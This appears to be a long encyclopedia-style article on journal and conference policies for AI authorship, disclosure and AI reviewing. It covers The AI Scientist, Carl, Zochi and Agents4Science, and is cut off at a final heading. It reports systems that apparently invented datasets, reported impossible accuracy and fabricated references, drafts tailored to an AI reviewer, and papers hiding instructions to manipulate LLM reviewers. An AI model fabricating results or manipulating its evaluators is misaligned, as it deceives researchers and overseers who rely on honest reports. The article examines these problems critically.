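# Should AI-generated research papers be accepted at scientific conferences and journals?

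## The ChatGPT co-author papers and the rules on AI authors and reviewers

An AI-generated research paper is a scientific paper for which an AI system did most or all of the research and writing, regardless of who is listed as the author. These systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from text and answer in ordinary language. Journals and conferences have argued over AI's place in scientific papers since shortly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Almost all of them refuse to name an AI as an author. Several have changed their positions on AI-written text, and the rules on research that an AI did largely by itself are still unclear.

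### How a paper gets published

Authors send a manuscript to a journal or a conference. An editor looks it over and may turn it away at once, which researchers call a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor sends it in confidence to a few specialists, who write reports on its strengths and faults. This is peer review. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes, and can still reject it after acceptance if doubts arise about its integrity, according to ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*. (ICMJE is the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow.)

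In computer science, much of the most prestigious work appears at conferences rather than in journals. Main-conference papers appear in the conference's proceedings. Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference that accept preliminary work and are easier to get into. Authors can also post a preprint on a public server such as arXiv or medRxiv, before peer review or without it. Reviewers rarely repeat a paper's experiments. They judge what the authors report, so peer review depends a good deal on authors being honest and available to answer questions later.

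Whether venues should accept AI papers involves at least three questions. The first is whether an AI may be listed as an author, which concerns credit and responsibility. The second is whether people may submit text that an AI wrote, which can come up even when humans did all the experiments. The third is whether a venue may publish research that an AI carried out, which comes up even if human authors rewrote every sentence and put their names on the paper. Most journals now refuse AI authors but allow AI-written text.

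### ChatGPT in the author list

In December 2022, the journal Oncoscience published an opinion article that used the reasoning of Pascal's wager to consider whether to take the drug rapamycin. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, used ChatGPT to generate the argument and listed the chatbot as first author. In January 2023, The Verge described the article as one of a small number of papers and preprints that credited LLMs, whose contributions varied from paper to paper.

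ChatGPT was usually removed as an author later, as happened with two other papers. In December 2022, Tiffany Kung and colleagues posted a medRxiv preprint that tested ChatGPT on the US medical licensing exam and listed it as third author. When PLOS Digital Health published the paper in February 2023, ChatGPT was no longer an author. Siobhan O'Connor's editorial on AI in nursing education, in Nurse Education in Practice, also named ChatGPT as co-author. That journal later issued a correction removing it, while Oncoscience kept ChatGPT as an author of its paper.

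Publishers reacted within weeks. Magdalena Skipper, editor-in-chief of Nature, told The Verge that the journal had "felt compelled to clarify our position". Its owner, Springer Nature, ruled out LLM authors and told researchers to document any use of an LLM in the methods section. Science also ruled that "an AI program cannot be an author" (as quoted in slides from the National Academies), and went further by banning AI-generated text and figures unless its editors had given explicit permission. On 13 February 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, held that AI tools cannot be authors because "they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" (COPE, 2023). ICMJE adopted the same position later that year.

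### What has changed since

The ban on AI authors remains in place. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* currently states that chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Springer Nature's wording has become slightly firmer. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* policy used to state that LLMs "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria". The newer *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* drops the word "currently" and gives the reason that LLMs "cannot take accountability for the work".

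Journals have mostly become more permissive about AI-written text. Science's ban lasted less than ten months. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reported in November that authors could use AI in writing if they noted it in the cover letter and the acknowledgments. By 2026 Science no longer asked for a declaration for language editing, literature searches or help with gathering references, according to Manusights, a company that checks manuscripts for authors. AI-generated images still need an editor's permission. Elsevier expanded its list of permitted uses in August 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, lists idea generation and finding research gaps among them, and asks for a declaration when a tool makes substantive changes to structure or content.

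PLOS, a non-profit publisher, has moved the same way. In May 2026, its *Ethical Publishing Practice* required authors to report AI contributions in a dedicated section, stating which tools they used, how they checked the output, and which parts of the article were affected. Manusights found that by October PLOS no longer wanted disclosure of AI language improvements, though authors still had to declare AI that generated or revised content or supported the research. PLOS Medicine (2026) published an editorial explaining the updated policies on 2 December. Manusights notes that the journal allows AI-generated figures for illustration or for summarising results if the legend declares them and they do not misrepresent primary data.

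Springer Nature, by contrast, used to exempt "AI assisted copy editing" from declaration and now asks authors to declare it. The sanctions for not disclosing AI use have also grown. ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026) and now warns that nondisclosure "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances". COPE's revised guidelines list undisclosed AI involvement as grounds for retraction (Retraction Watch, *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*).

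None of this settles what happens to a paper when an AI did the research and the authors disclose it. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts uses into green, amber and red. Red covers AI-generated hypotheses or conclusions that authors present "as human-derived", and core reasoning from an LLM "without disclosure". One of the document's core principles is that AI "must not determine conclusions", which would rule out a fully AI-generated paper even with disclosure, although the wording of the red category could suggest that disclosure is enough. The May 2026 PLOS text was clearer. It required every hypothesis, interpretation and conclusion to represent "the authors' own ideas", which a person who signs an AI's research cannot promise.

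### The accountability argument

ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets out four criteria for authorship, and a person must meet all of them. They are a fair test of how much of an author's role an AI could fill.

1. *A substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data.* An AI system that proposes a hypothesis and runs the analysis has done this in any ordinary sense. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a review in Frontiers in Genetics, starts from tools "capable of performing research independently" and still denies them authorship on other grounds.
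2. *Drafting the work or reviewing it critically.* LLMs draft whole papers, so they meet this one most easily of all.
3. *Final approval of the version for publication.* A model will output its approval if somebody prompts it to. But an author's approval counts because the author could have withheld it, and a user who gets a refusal from a model can simply ask again. In an earlier essay, Pennock, in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, located authorship here, in "authorizing the paper as a fair representation of the evidence" more than in writing the text.
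4. *Agreement to be accountable, so that questions about any part of the work get investigated and resolved.* An AI could do some of this. With its logs and code intact it might explain an analysis better than a co-author who has forgotten the details. It has no career or reputation to lose, though, and the company behind it may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone finds the error.

The exclusion of AI therefore rests on the last two criteria, approval and accountability, and mostly on accountability. ICMJE tells researchers not to use the criteria to exclude colleagues who did the work by denying them the chance to draft or approve the paper, so it would be unfair to exclude an AI because no one had asked for its approval.

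Some of the reasons for saying that an AI cannot be accountable are more durable than others. COPE points out that AI tools cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright because they are not legal entities, but a legislature could change their legal status. Pennock argues that AI agents cannot bear moral responsibility for what they contribute. Answering that objection would take a different kind of AI or a different view of what moral responsibility requires, rather than a new law.

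One objection is that human co-authors often fail the test too. The statistician on a clinical paper may know nothing about the assay, and a senior author may have written none of the text. ICMJE's standard doesn't require authors to understand everything, but they should be able to identify who is responsible for the other parts and have confidence in those colleagues' integrity. A question about one part can then be passed to the co-author responsible for it. If an AI produced that part, it can't take responsibility, so a human has to answer instead. The objection does expose a weakness in the rule, though, because the rule guarantees that a human can be blamed for the paper, and that person may understand very little of it. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a similar warning that heavy reliance on AI agents could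 leave no clear human responsible when errors cause harm.

The other objection is that if an AI designed a study and the journal permits only human names, readers will credit the humans with the design, and the humans have an incentive not to correct them. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes dividing AI contributions into four levels (tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer) and giving each a form of credit. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference, required each paper to list an AI as first author.

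### Disclosure instead of authorship

The usual reply is that an author list both gives credit and assigns responsibility, and that a separate statement can describe what the AI did without implying that the AI can answer for it. Pennock says scientists who use AI agents have a duty to oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the research afterwards. This seems right, though limited. It gives readers information that a ban on AI authors would otherwise hide, and it keeps a person responsible for the work.

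Disclosure works only if it is detailed and true. In the October 2026 essay *On AI Disclosures*, William Kretschmer (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences must urgently make detailed disclosures mandatory. Kretschmer had just served on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer were low-quality and AI-heavy. Half of those were obvious. The rest were harder to catch, and one earned positive scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages but not the empty proofs further on. One team admitted in its rebuttal that it had never read its own submission, which an LLM had written entirely, and that it had wanted to see whether the paper would get past human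 referees.

SODA already had a disclosure rule. Kretschmer calls it vague and so full of holes that it was "effectively useless", because authors who broke it rarely faced discipline and few of the well-meaning ones gave enough detail to help. That is a reason to write a better rule, but Kretschmer grants that disclosure will not solve everything, and authors who did not read their own paper are the least likely to describe its origins. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, wants researchers to keep a short record, as they work, of which choices the AI shaped. Such a record would be harder to improvise afterwards than a sentence in the acknowledgments.

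### How rarely authors disclose

The best-known figures come from *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), a study by two Peking University researchers that PNAS published in February 2026. It examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy; 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned authors from using AI, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. The study estimated the share of AI text statistically, for groups of papers rather than individual ones, and found that it grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

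They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements of AI use and found them in 76, about 0.1%. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. By then, the estimated share of AI content was about 40 times the share of papers that disclosed AI use, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of 40 AI-assisted papers for each one that discloses it.

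Some of the undisclosed AI use in that 39-to-1 ratio may have been within the rules, because the method cannot tell language polishing from ghostwriting, and some publishers exempted polishing. The count covered statements in the methods and acknowledgments, so it would miss a disclosure in a cover letter. He and Bu also did not know when journals adopted their policies, so their comparison between journals is a weak test of whether the policies work. Disclosure rates are higher in submissions. Two research letters covering JAMA Network and BMJ journals found that between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors disclosed AI use, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), which adds that even these figures are probably too low. Even with these caveats, the gap between AI use and disclosure is very large.

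It is less certain why authors don't disclose their AI use. He and Bu suggest that the rules are unclear and that authors fear editors and reviewers will think less of their work. That fear may be reasonable. In *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, Li (2026) reviewed 15 policy documents from 10 publishers and AI conferences and argues that such policies rarely tell reviewers how to interpret a disclosure, so authors who disclose take a risk without protection. Glynn, a critic interviewed by The Scientist, is less sympathetic and calls nondisclosure "a lie". Glynn also wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing", because nobody can say where light editing ends. On that point, the 2026 updates made the policies at Science and PLOS worse and Springer Nature's better, although authors may start to ignore a rule that makes them disclose every corrected comma.

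### Rules for reviewers and funders

The rules for reviewers began with confidentiality. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished manuscript into a public chatbot gives it to a company that may store it or train on it. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* calls manuscripts "privileged communication" and tells reviewers not to upload them to systems that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly agree. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers must also follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission first, and disclose what they used. RheumNow reports that JAMA's updated guidance forbids entering manuscripts or reviewer comments into any external AI platform.

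Other publishers have relaxed their rules. Springer Nature's earlier rule, *AI use by peer reviewers*, asked reviewers not to put manuscripts into generative AI tools. Its current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* lets them use secure or institutionally approved tools, and make limited use of manuscript content where the tool's data policies allow it. Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals* reports that the society expanded the permitted uses of AI for authors and reviewers in 2026, if they disclose the tool, its version and the instructions they gave it.

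The confidentiality argument concerns where a manuscript's text goes, so it is much weaker when the model runs on a system that retains no data. The remaining argument is that a human should judge the paper. Springer Nature puts delegating peer review to an LLM in its red category, and PLOS does not let AI tools serve as reviewers. Both rules would apply even with perfect data security, so they need a justification other than confidentiality.

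Most research funders, which use peer review to assess grant applications, also based their first AI rules on confidentiality. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. The Australian Research Council gave its assessors much the same instruction in July 2023, after applicants complained of reports that looked like ChatGPT's work. In December 2023, the US National Science Foundation prohibited reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools it had not approved, and encouraged applicants to state how they had used AI. UK Research and Innovation's September 2024 policy barred the use of generative AI in assessment but let applicants use it with care.

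In July 2025, NIH also announced limits on grant applications. For those submitted from 25 September 2025, it does not treat work "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own original ideas, and it caps each principal investigator at six applications a year. NIH had seen investigators submit more than 40 in a single round.

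## AI-generated papers sent to ordinary peer review: The AI Scientist, Carl and Zochi

Most of these rules concern people who use AI to help with their own papers, reviews or applications. In early 2025, Sakana AI, Autoscience Institute and Intology each built an AI system to carry out whole research projects and sent its papers to conference reviewers who normally judge human work. Each company had at least one paper pass peer review and announced it as a first. The companies differed in how much humans had helped and in whether anyone had warned the reviewers.

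### How The AI Scientist gets from a topic to a paper

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed The AI Scientist with academic researchers in Canada and Britain. The first version, from 2024, could only extend code that a human had prepared for each topic. (Beel and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of the project covers only that version.) The second, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe, writes its code from scratch. It is a program that passes work between existing LLMs, in roughly these steps:

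1. *Ideas.* Given a broad topic, the system writes short research proposals. It searches a database of published papers to check whether somebody has already done the work.
2. *Experiments.* It gets a simple version of the experiment running, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. At every stage it tries several versions of the code in parallel. If a version crashes or produces a misleading graph, the system marks it as buggy and may try to repair it. An LLM picks the best working version to carry into the next stage.
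3. *Repeats.* It reruns the chosen experiments with different random starting values, so that the paper can report averages and how much the results vary.
4. *Writing.* An LLM drafts the paper in one pass and then revises it. A model that can read images checks the figures against their captions.

The team gave the system the theme of a workshop and got about twenty ideas, then changed the prompt to ask for real-world applications and got about twenty more. They picked three of these ideas, ran each through the system several times, and chose the best manuscript for each idea to submit. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text.

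Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is a fair response to the question of whether humans wrote the paper, but a professor who submits the best work of a large group does not usually present it as evidence of what the group typically produces.

### The agreement with the workshop

The three papers went to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on the limitations of deep learning that welcomes negative results. It was part of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the experiment beforehand. The reviewers were in effect its human subjects, so the researchers also got approval from the University of British Columbia's research ethics board.

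According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team settled on three papers after talking to the organisers, to avoid overburdening reviewers. The reviewers knew that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might be AI-generated. Yamada and colleagues write in one sentence of their report that reviewers learned of the experiment only afterwards, but this is probably a mistake, because it conflicts with the rest of the report and with the company's other accounts.

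One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in about the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed in advance, because researchers had not yet decided whether AI-generated work belongs in the scientific record.

Because of the withdrawal, the organisers never wrote a meta-review, the summary judgement that weighs the reviews and can overrule them. Sakana AI acknowledged that the organisers might in theory have rejected the paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the team's later article in Nature (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reports that the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. "Passed peer review" therefore means that the reviewers' scores were high enough, which is a reasonable use of the phrase, but the workshop never formally accepted the paper.

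### Faults in the successful paper

The paper tested whether a neural network handles new combinations of familiar parts better if its training penalises abrupt changes in how it represents its input from one step to the next. On made-up arithmetic expressions, the penalty didn't improve performance and sometimes made it worse.

The team checked the code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which could seriously distort the results. The paper credited the LSTM, a well-known type of network, to a 2016 source instead of its inventors' 1997 paper. One caption described a graph incorrectly, and another figure contradicted the text about which model had done better.

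The text also left it unclear which part of the network the penalty applied to. The code applied it to the input embeddings, but the team worried that readers would think it applied to the network's hidden states. At least one reviewer, the one who gave the paper a 7, seems to have made this mistake. Another reviewer, who gave it a 6, chose a confidence level that the form defines as meaning the reviewer "quite likely" did not understand central parts of the paper.

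Many workshop papers written by people have similar faults. The team reviewed all three papers and concluded that none met the standard of ICLR's main conference, though one was good enough for a workshop.

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, found worse problems in separate tests of AI Scientist-v2, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). The system reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100% on a task where such scores were impossible because Shah's team had added noise to the data. It and another system, Agent Laboratory, sometimes appeared to invent a dataset, analyze it, and report that they had used the original. A reviewer who reads only the manuscript is unlikely to notice this. Shah wants journals and conferences to also check the code and logs of AI research, which seems a sensible minimum.

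### What one success in three can show

Sakana AI put the usual acceptance rate at workshops like this one at 60–70%. If each paper has a 65% chance and the decisions are independent, the chance that all three typical papers are rejected is 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35, or about 4%, so at least one would be accepted about 96% of the time. Exactly one would be accepted about 24% of the time (3 × 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.35), so one or none would be accepted about 28% of the time. Lu and colleagues give this workshop's actual rate as 70%, which raises the chance of at least one acceptance to 97% and lowers the chance of one or none to 22%.

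Three ordinary submissions would therefore probably yield at least one acceptance. One in three is slightly below the ordinary rate, but typical authors would get that result often enough that it can't show the AI's papers are below average either.

The human selection makes the success rate even harder to interpret. Human authors also choose which work to submit, but few choose from forty ideas and several finished drafts of each. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that survived review, not how often it would. They have good evidence that it could, because three reviewers gave a paper that no human had edited scores high enough for acceptance. A venue deciding whether to admit AI-generated papers needs to know the success rate, because it would have to deal with whatever people sent, including papers that had been filtered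 much less.

### Carl and Zochi

Autoscience's system, Carl, had three of four papers accepted at ICLR 2025 workshops, about as many as would be accepted from a typical set of four. Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first...*, reported these results and another acceptance, which the company announced in April. Undark reports that the amount of human input varied between papers. It credits the papers to Carl but does not report whose names were on the submissions. The reviewers did not know that an AI was involved.

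Sakana AI gave more detail about a rival group's papers in ICLR's Tiny Papers track. It did not name the group, but the description appears to fit Carl. By Sakana AI's account, humans wrote the related-work sections, polished the language, and corrected the citations and formatting. The reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted the papers. Sakana AI had an interest in playing down a competitor, although it linked to the published reviews.

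Intology's Zochi had the most impressive result of the three. After having papers accepted at ICLR workshops, it got one into the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading conference on language processing. The paper was about jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to ignore its safety restrictions. The meeting received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, about one in five (ACL, 2025). According to Intology's *zochi publishes a paper*, the paper's meta-review score was in the top 8.2% of submissions.

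Lenient standards might explain Sakana's result but not this one, since a typical paper would have had about a 20% chance of acceptance. Intology also said it had submitted only one paper. However, it chose a paper it considered valuable, and a workshop had already reviewed an earlier version.

Humans did more for Zochi's paper than for The AI Scientist's. They chose the research area, made the figures, fixed formatting and small writing errors, and checked all the results and code. They also wrote the rebuttal (the authors' reply to the reviewers) without using Zochi. Intology's claim that Zochi "independently" passed peer review is too strong, because answering reviewers is part of peer review at such a conference.

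Intology kept humans as the authors and recommended naming AI systems in the acknowledgements, in line with most journals' rules. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper under two human names, Zhou and Arel. Intology described its checks at length but did not mention telling ACL's organisers or reviewers that an AI had done the research.

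### The dispute over volunteer reviewers

Some academics accused the companies of using volunteer reviewers for publicity. Reviewers work unpaid because they expect to help colleagues and their field. A company that submits its system's papers gets a free expert evaluation of its product and, if the papers are accepted, a result it can publicize.

Sakana AI has the best defence. It still got plenty of publicity from the reviewers' work, but it had the organisers' agreement and ethics approval, and reviewers could opt out. Autoscience's co-founder, Eliot Cowan, told Undark that the company was building systems to hold experiments to the ethical standards of an academic institution, with safeguards against plagiarism and false attribution. His statement covers how Carl does research, but not whether reviewers should know about it.

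Intology replied that it had sent only one paper to avoid overwhelming the review process, and that people should judge contributions "by their substance rather than their source". This argument has some merit, because if the work is sound and a human takes responsibility for it, the reviewer loses no more time than on any other paper. But reviewers can learn whether the work is sound only by reviewing it, and a reviewer who knew that an AI had run the experiments might reasonably ask to see the code.

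There is also a case for not telling reviewers which papers are AI-generated. Sakana AI raised the possibility that reviewers should first judge the science on its merits, to avoid bias against AI. Its arrangement at ICLR handled this well by telling reviewers that the pool might include AI-generated papers, but not which ones they were. Asking the organisers for permission takes a company very little effort, so it is hard to see a good excuse for not doing so.

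### The Nature article and its critics

In March 2026 the Sakana team published its full account in Nature. Most of the new evidence came from an automated reviewer, an LLM that writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision. The team tested it on papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers it would accept and the share of rejected papers it would reject. It scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Human reviewers scored 66% in a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two committees judged the same papers.

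The averages are equal, but the automated reviewer erred more often by accepting papers and the human reviewers by rejecting them. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer would have accepted 52% of those that ICLR rejected and rejected 17% of those that ICLR accepted. The corresponding figures for the human reviewers at NeurIPS were 17% and 52%. Lu and colleagues warn that the comparison is inexact because the two sets of papers differ. Even so, a reviewer this lenient would be poor at deciding which papers a conference should accept, though it may still be useful for ranking AI systems.

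They used it mainly for ranking. Papers scored higher when The AI Scientist ran on a newer model or had more computing power for its experiments. The model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Papers from the best recent models scored close to the borderline for a workshop. Each paper took from several hours to more than 15 hours to produce. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, Jeff Clune, one of the team's leaders, put the cost at about $140 per paper.

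The critics Scientific American interviewed were not very impressed. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a workshop that accepts 70%. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London saw no real novelty in the approach. Clune largely agreed about the papers, calling them "okay but not great". He expects "a lot of slop and garbage" in the short term, but he also expects AI systems to become far better scientists than people later.

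Schneider is right about quality, but a student might need a semester to write a first workshop paper. A mediocre paper that costs $140 may be more of a problem for the people who run peer review than an excellent one. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, expected AI-written papers to make matters "much worse". Sakana AI watermarks its papers and recommends that others do the same, but this helps only with authors who are willing to be identified.

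### Whether the 2025 findings still hold

These results came from models that are now old. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, September 2026) describes a Google system that starts from the problem and code of a paper already accepted at a top conference and tries to beat its results. It succeeded on 86 of 107 problems, with a median improvement of 7.7%. Each paper took about two and a half days and cost about $3,800, far more than one from The AI Scientist.

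Nam and colleagues scored the papers mainly with AI reviewers. One of these, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was not used to develop the system. It would have accepted 72% of ScientistTwo's papers, compared with 76% of a sample of human papers from NeurIPS 2025 and 97% of a sample of human ICML 2026 spotlight papers. It would have accepted none of the three AI Scientist-v2 papers or two Zochi papers it scored.

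That is a big change in a year and a half if the AI reviewer is reliable, but there are reasons to doubt that it is. If the two Zochi papers include the one at ACL, the AI reviewer disagreed sharply with the human ones. ScientistTwo also revises its drafts to satisfy a different AI reviewer, ScholarPeer. In a test on 49 problems, a second round of revision raised ScholarPeer's average score from 6.9 to 7.6, while the Stanford reviewer's fell from 5.8 to 5.7. The second round seems to have tailored the papers to ScholarPeer more than it improved them.

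The evidence from human reviewers is more persuasive. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human papers and rated the two groups equal overall, with ScientistTwo's papers slightly weaker on method and stronger on experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues got a much less favorable result two months earlier. They distrust blind review as a test of AI research, partly because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Instead, they took the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an AI agent with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits. The original authors then scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

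The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents' failures were mostly errors of judgement. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours after small, weak tests, and then kept going with poor ones. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. They spent less than half of their budget for model use, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of their AI reviewers, recommended accepting early drafts.

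Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own views on how to answer the question. But rerunning one project with a different model and software produced much the same failures, and the graders' complaints were too basic to be matters of taste.

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a stronger model can't explain the difference. ScientistTwo has a much more elaborate system for testing and revising ideas. Its task is also easier, because a human has already found a worthwhile problem and a benchmark shows whether a new method is better. The agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) gives similar evidence. An agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers, which AI reviewers placed at or near workshop standard and below main conference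 standard, with low marks for novelty.

The careless errors of 2025 look fixable. Before ScientistTwo had a step for checking references, 19 of about 1,800 did not exist, and afterwards none were false. A similar step raised the number of papers that matched their code from 38 of 49 to all 49. The Sakana team judged that none of its papers met the main-conference standard. That judgment can no longer be assumed to hold for AI-generated papers that improve on a known benchmark, which are common in machine learning. It still held for open-ended questions in mid-2026, although Kirgis and colleagues had not yet run their planned tests on newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

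## Agents4Science 2025 and the use of AI as a reviewer

Unlike the venues that reviewed papers by The AI Scientist, Carl and Zochi, Agents4Science considered only papers produced mostly by AI, and LLMs did the first round of reviewing. Researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI organised the one-day online conference, held on 22 October 2025, and more than 1,800 people registered.

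The Agents4Science organisers argued on the conference's website, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), that bans on AI authors encourage researchers to hide or play down AI's contribution, which makes its role in research hard to study. Agents4Science reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI to be the first author and to do the coding, figures and writing. Humans could suggest ideas, check the output and give feedback, as long as they documented their involvement. The conference made all papers and reviews public and let authors submit the same work elsewhere.

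### From 315 submissions to 48 papers

Agents4Science 2025 received 315 submissions, according to the organisers' own report, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). The organisers rejected 62 as incomplete, and three LLMs reviewed each of the remaining 253. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 out of 6 each went to a human expert, who did not see the LLMs' reviews. The other 174 received no human review. The organisers then weighed the human and LLM reviews and accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions.

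Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. They chose from four levels:

- A: humans did at least 95%.
- B: humans did 50–95%.
- C: AI did 50–95%.
- D: AI did at least 95%.

Papers at level D for every stage made up 23.3% of the complete submissions but only 14.9% of the accepted papers. This means about 7 of these 59 papers were accepted (12%), compared with about 41 of the other 194 (21%). Bianchi and colleagues think the drop suggests that better papers tended to have more human involvement.

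They may be right, but the evidence is weak. With only seven acceptances in the group, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. The gap also nearly disappears in a broader comparison. The conference accepted about 18% of the papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage (C or D throughout), and about 20% of the others. If human help made a difference, a fairly small amount seems to have been enough.

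The levels are also self-reported. Two colleagues could honestly disagree about whether a weekend spent steering a model counts as 4% of the work or 20%, and authors at a conference for AI-generated research had some reason to credit the AI.

### What the LLM reviewers got right and wrong

The three reviewers were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers gave them the same instructions, which they had tuned on old ICLR papers so that the LLMs' scores would track those of human reviewers. The three models' scores still differed widely.

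| LLM reviewer | Average score (1 to 6) | Average distance from the human expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The distances cover only the 79 papers that a human also reviewed. The average correlation between pairs of LLM reviewers was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The LLM reviewers agreed moderately about which papers were better, but hardly at all about how good the papers were.

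Gemini's high scores affected which papers reached human review. A 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the other two reviewers average exactly 4, which was enough to advance a paper. GPT-5's scores were close to the human scores, which suggests it was about as strict as the human reviewers but does not show that it could tell good papers from bad ones. A reviewer that gave every paper the typical human score might also have come close.

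Some of the criticism was useful. One LLM noticed that a paper gave the same statistic as 0.0148 in its text and 0.005 in its table. All three LLMs found that another paper's abstract contradicted its contents, including on which biomarker best predicted a disease's course. An LLM and a human both criticized a third paper's transport model as too simplified to be very informative about real networks.

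Gemini's reviews also overpraised papers. One called a paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the good results.

A separate program searched the web for every reference. It found no suspect references in 111 of the 253 papers (about 44%) and flagged at least one in each of the others. Some of the flags may be false alarms, because a search can miss a real work. Even so, this is a poor record for papers whose human co-authors could have checked the references. Another program detected hidden instructions meant to manipulate the LLM reviewers in two papers, and the organisers accepted neither.

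### Whether the conference was a good test

The organisers called Agents4Science "a controlled and low-risk environment", which is mostly fair. Everyone involved knew what they were reading, unlike Carl's reviewers. Human experts had to read only 79 of the 253 papers. Authors also wrote openly about what went wrong, including invented references, faulty code and exaggerated findings. Ordinary journals rarely get such candour, since few authors disclose AI use at all.

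The lack of human papers for comparison seriously limits Agents4Science 2025 as a test of AI research. Readers can't infer from the 19% acceptance rate how the 48 accepted papers would have done elsewhere, especially because LLMs did the initial screening. The human reviewers also found some of the work technically correct but lacking in creativity, a problem that checking references can't fix.

Some researchers reject AI reviewing however good the models are. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had worked on peer review for ICML 2026. Among those who had not used an LLM and explained why, about 12% of reviewers and 22% of area chairs (who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions) thought peer review belongs to "peers, and not machines". This objection is weaker against Agents4Science, which announced its methods and left the final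 decisions to people, than against conferences where authors expect human reviewers but get AI reviews.

### How many reviews AI already writes

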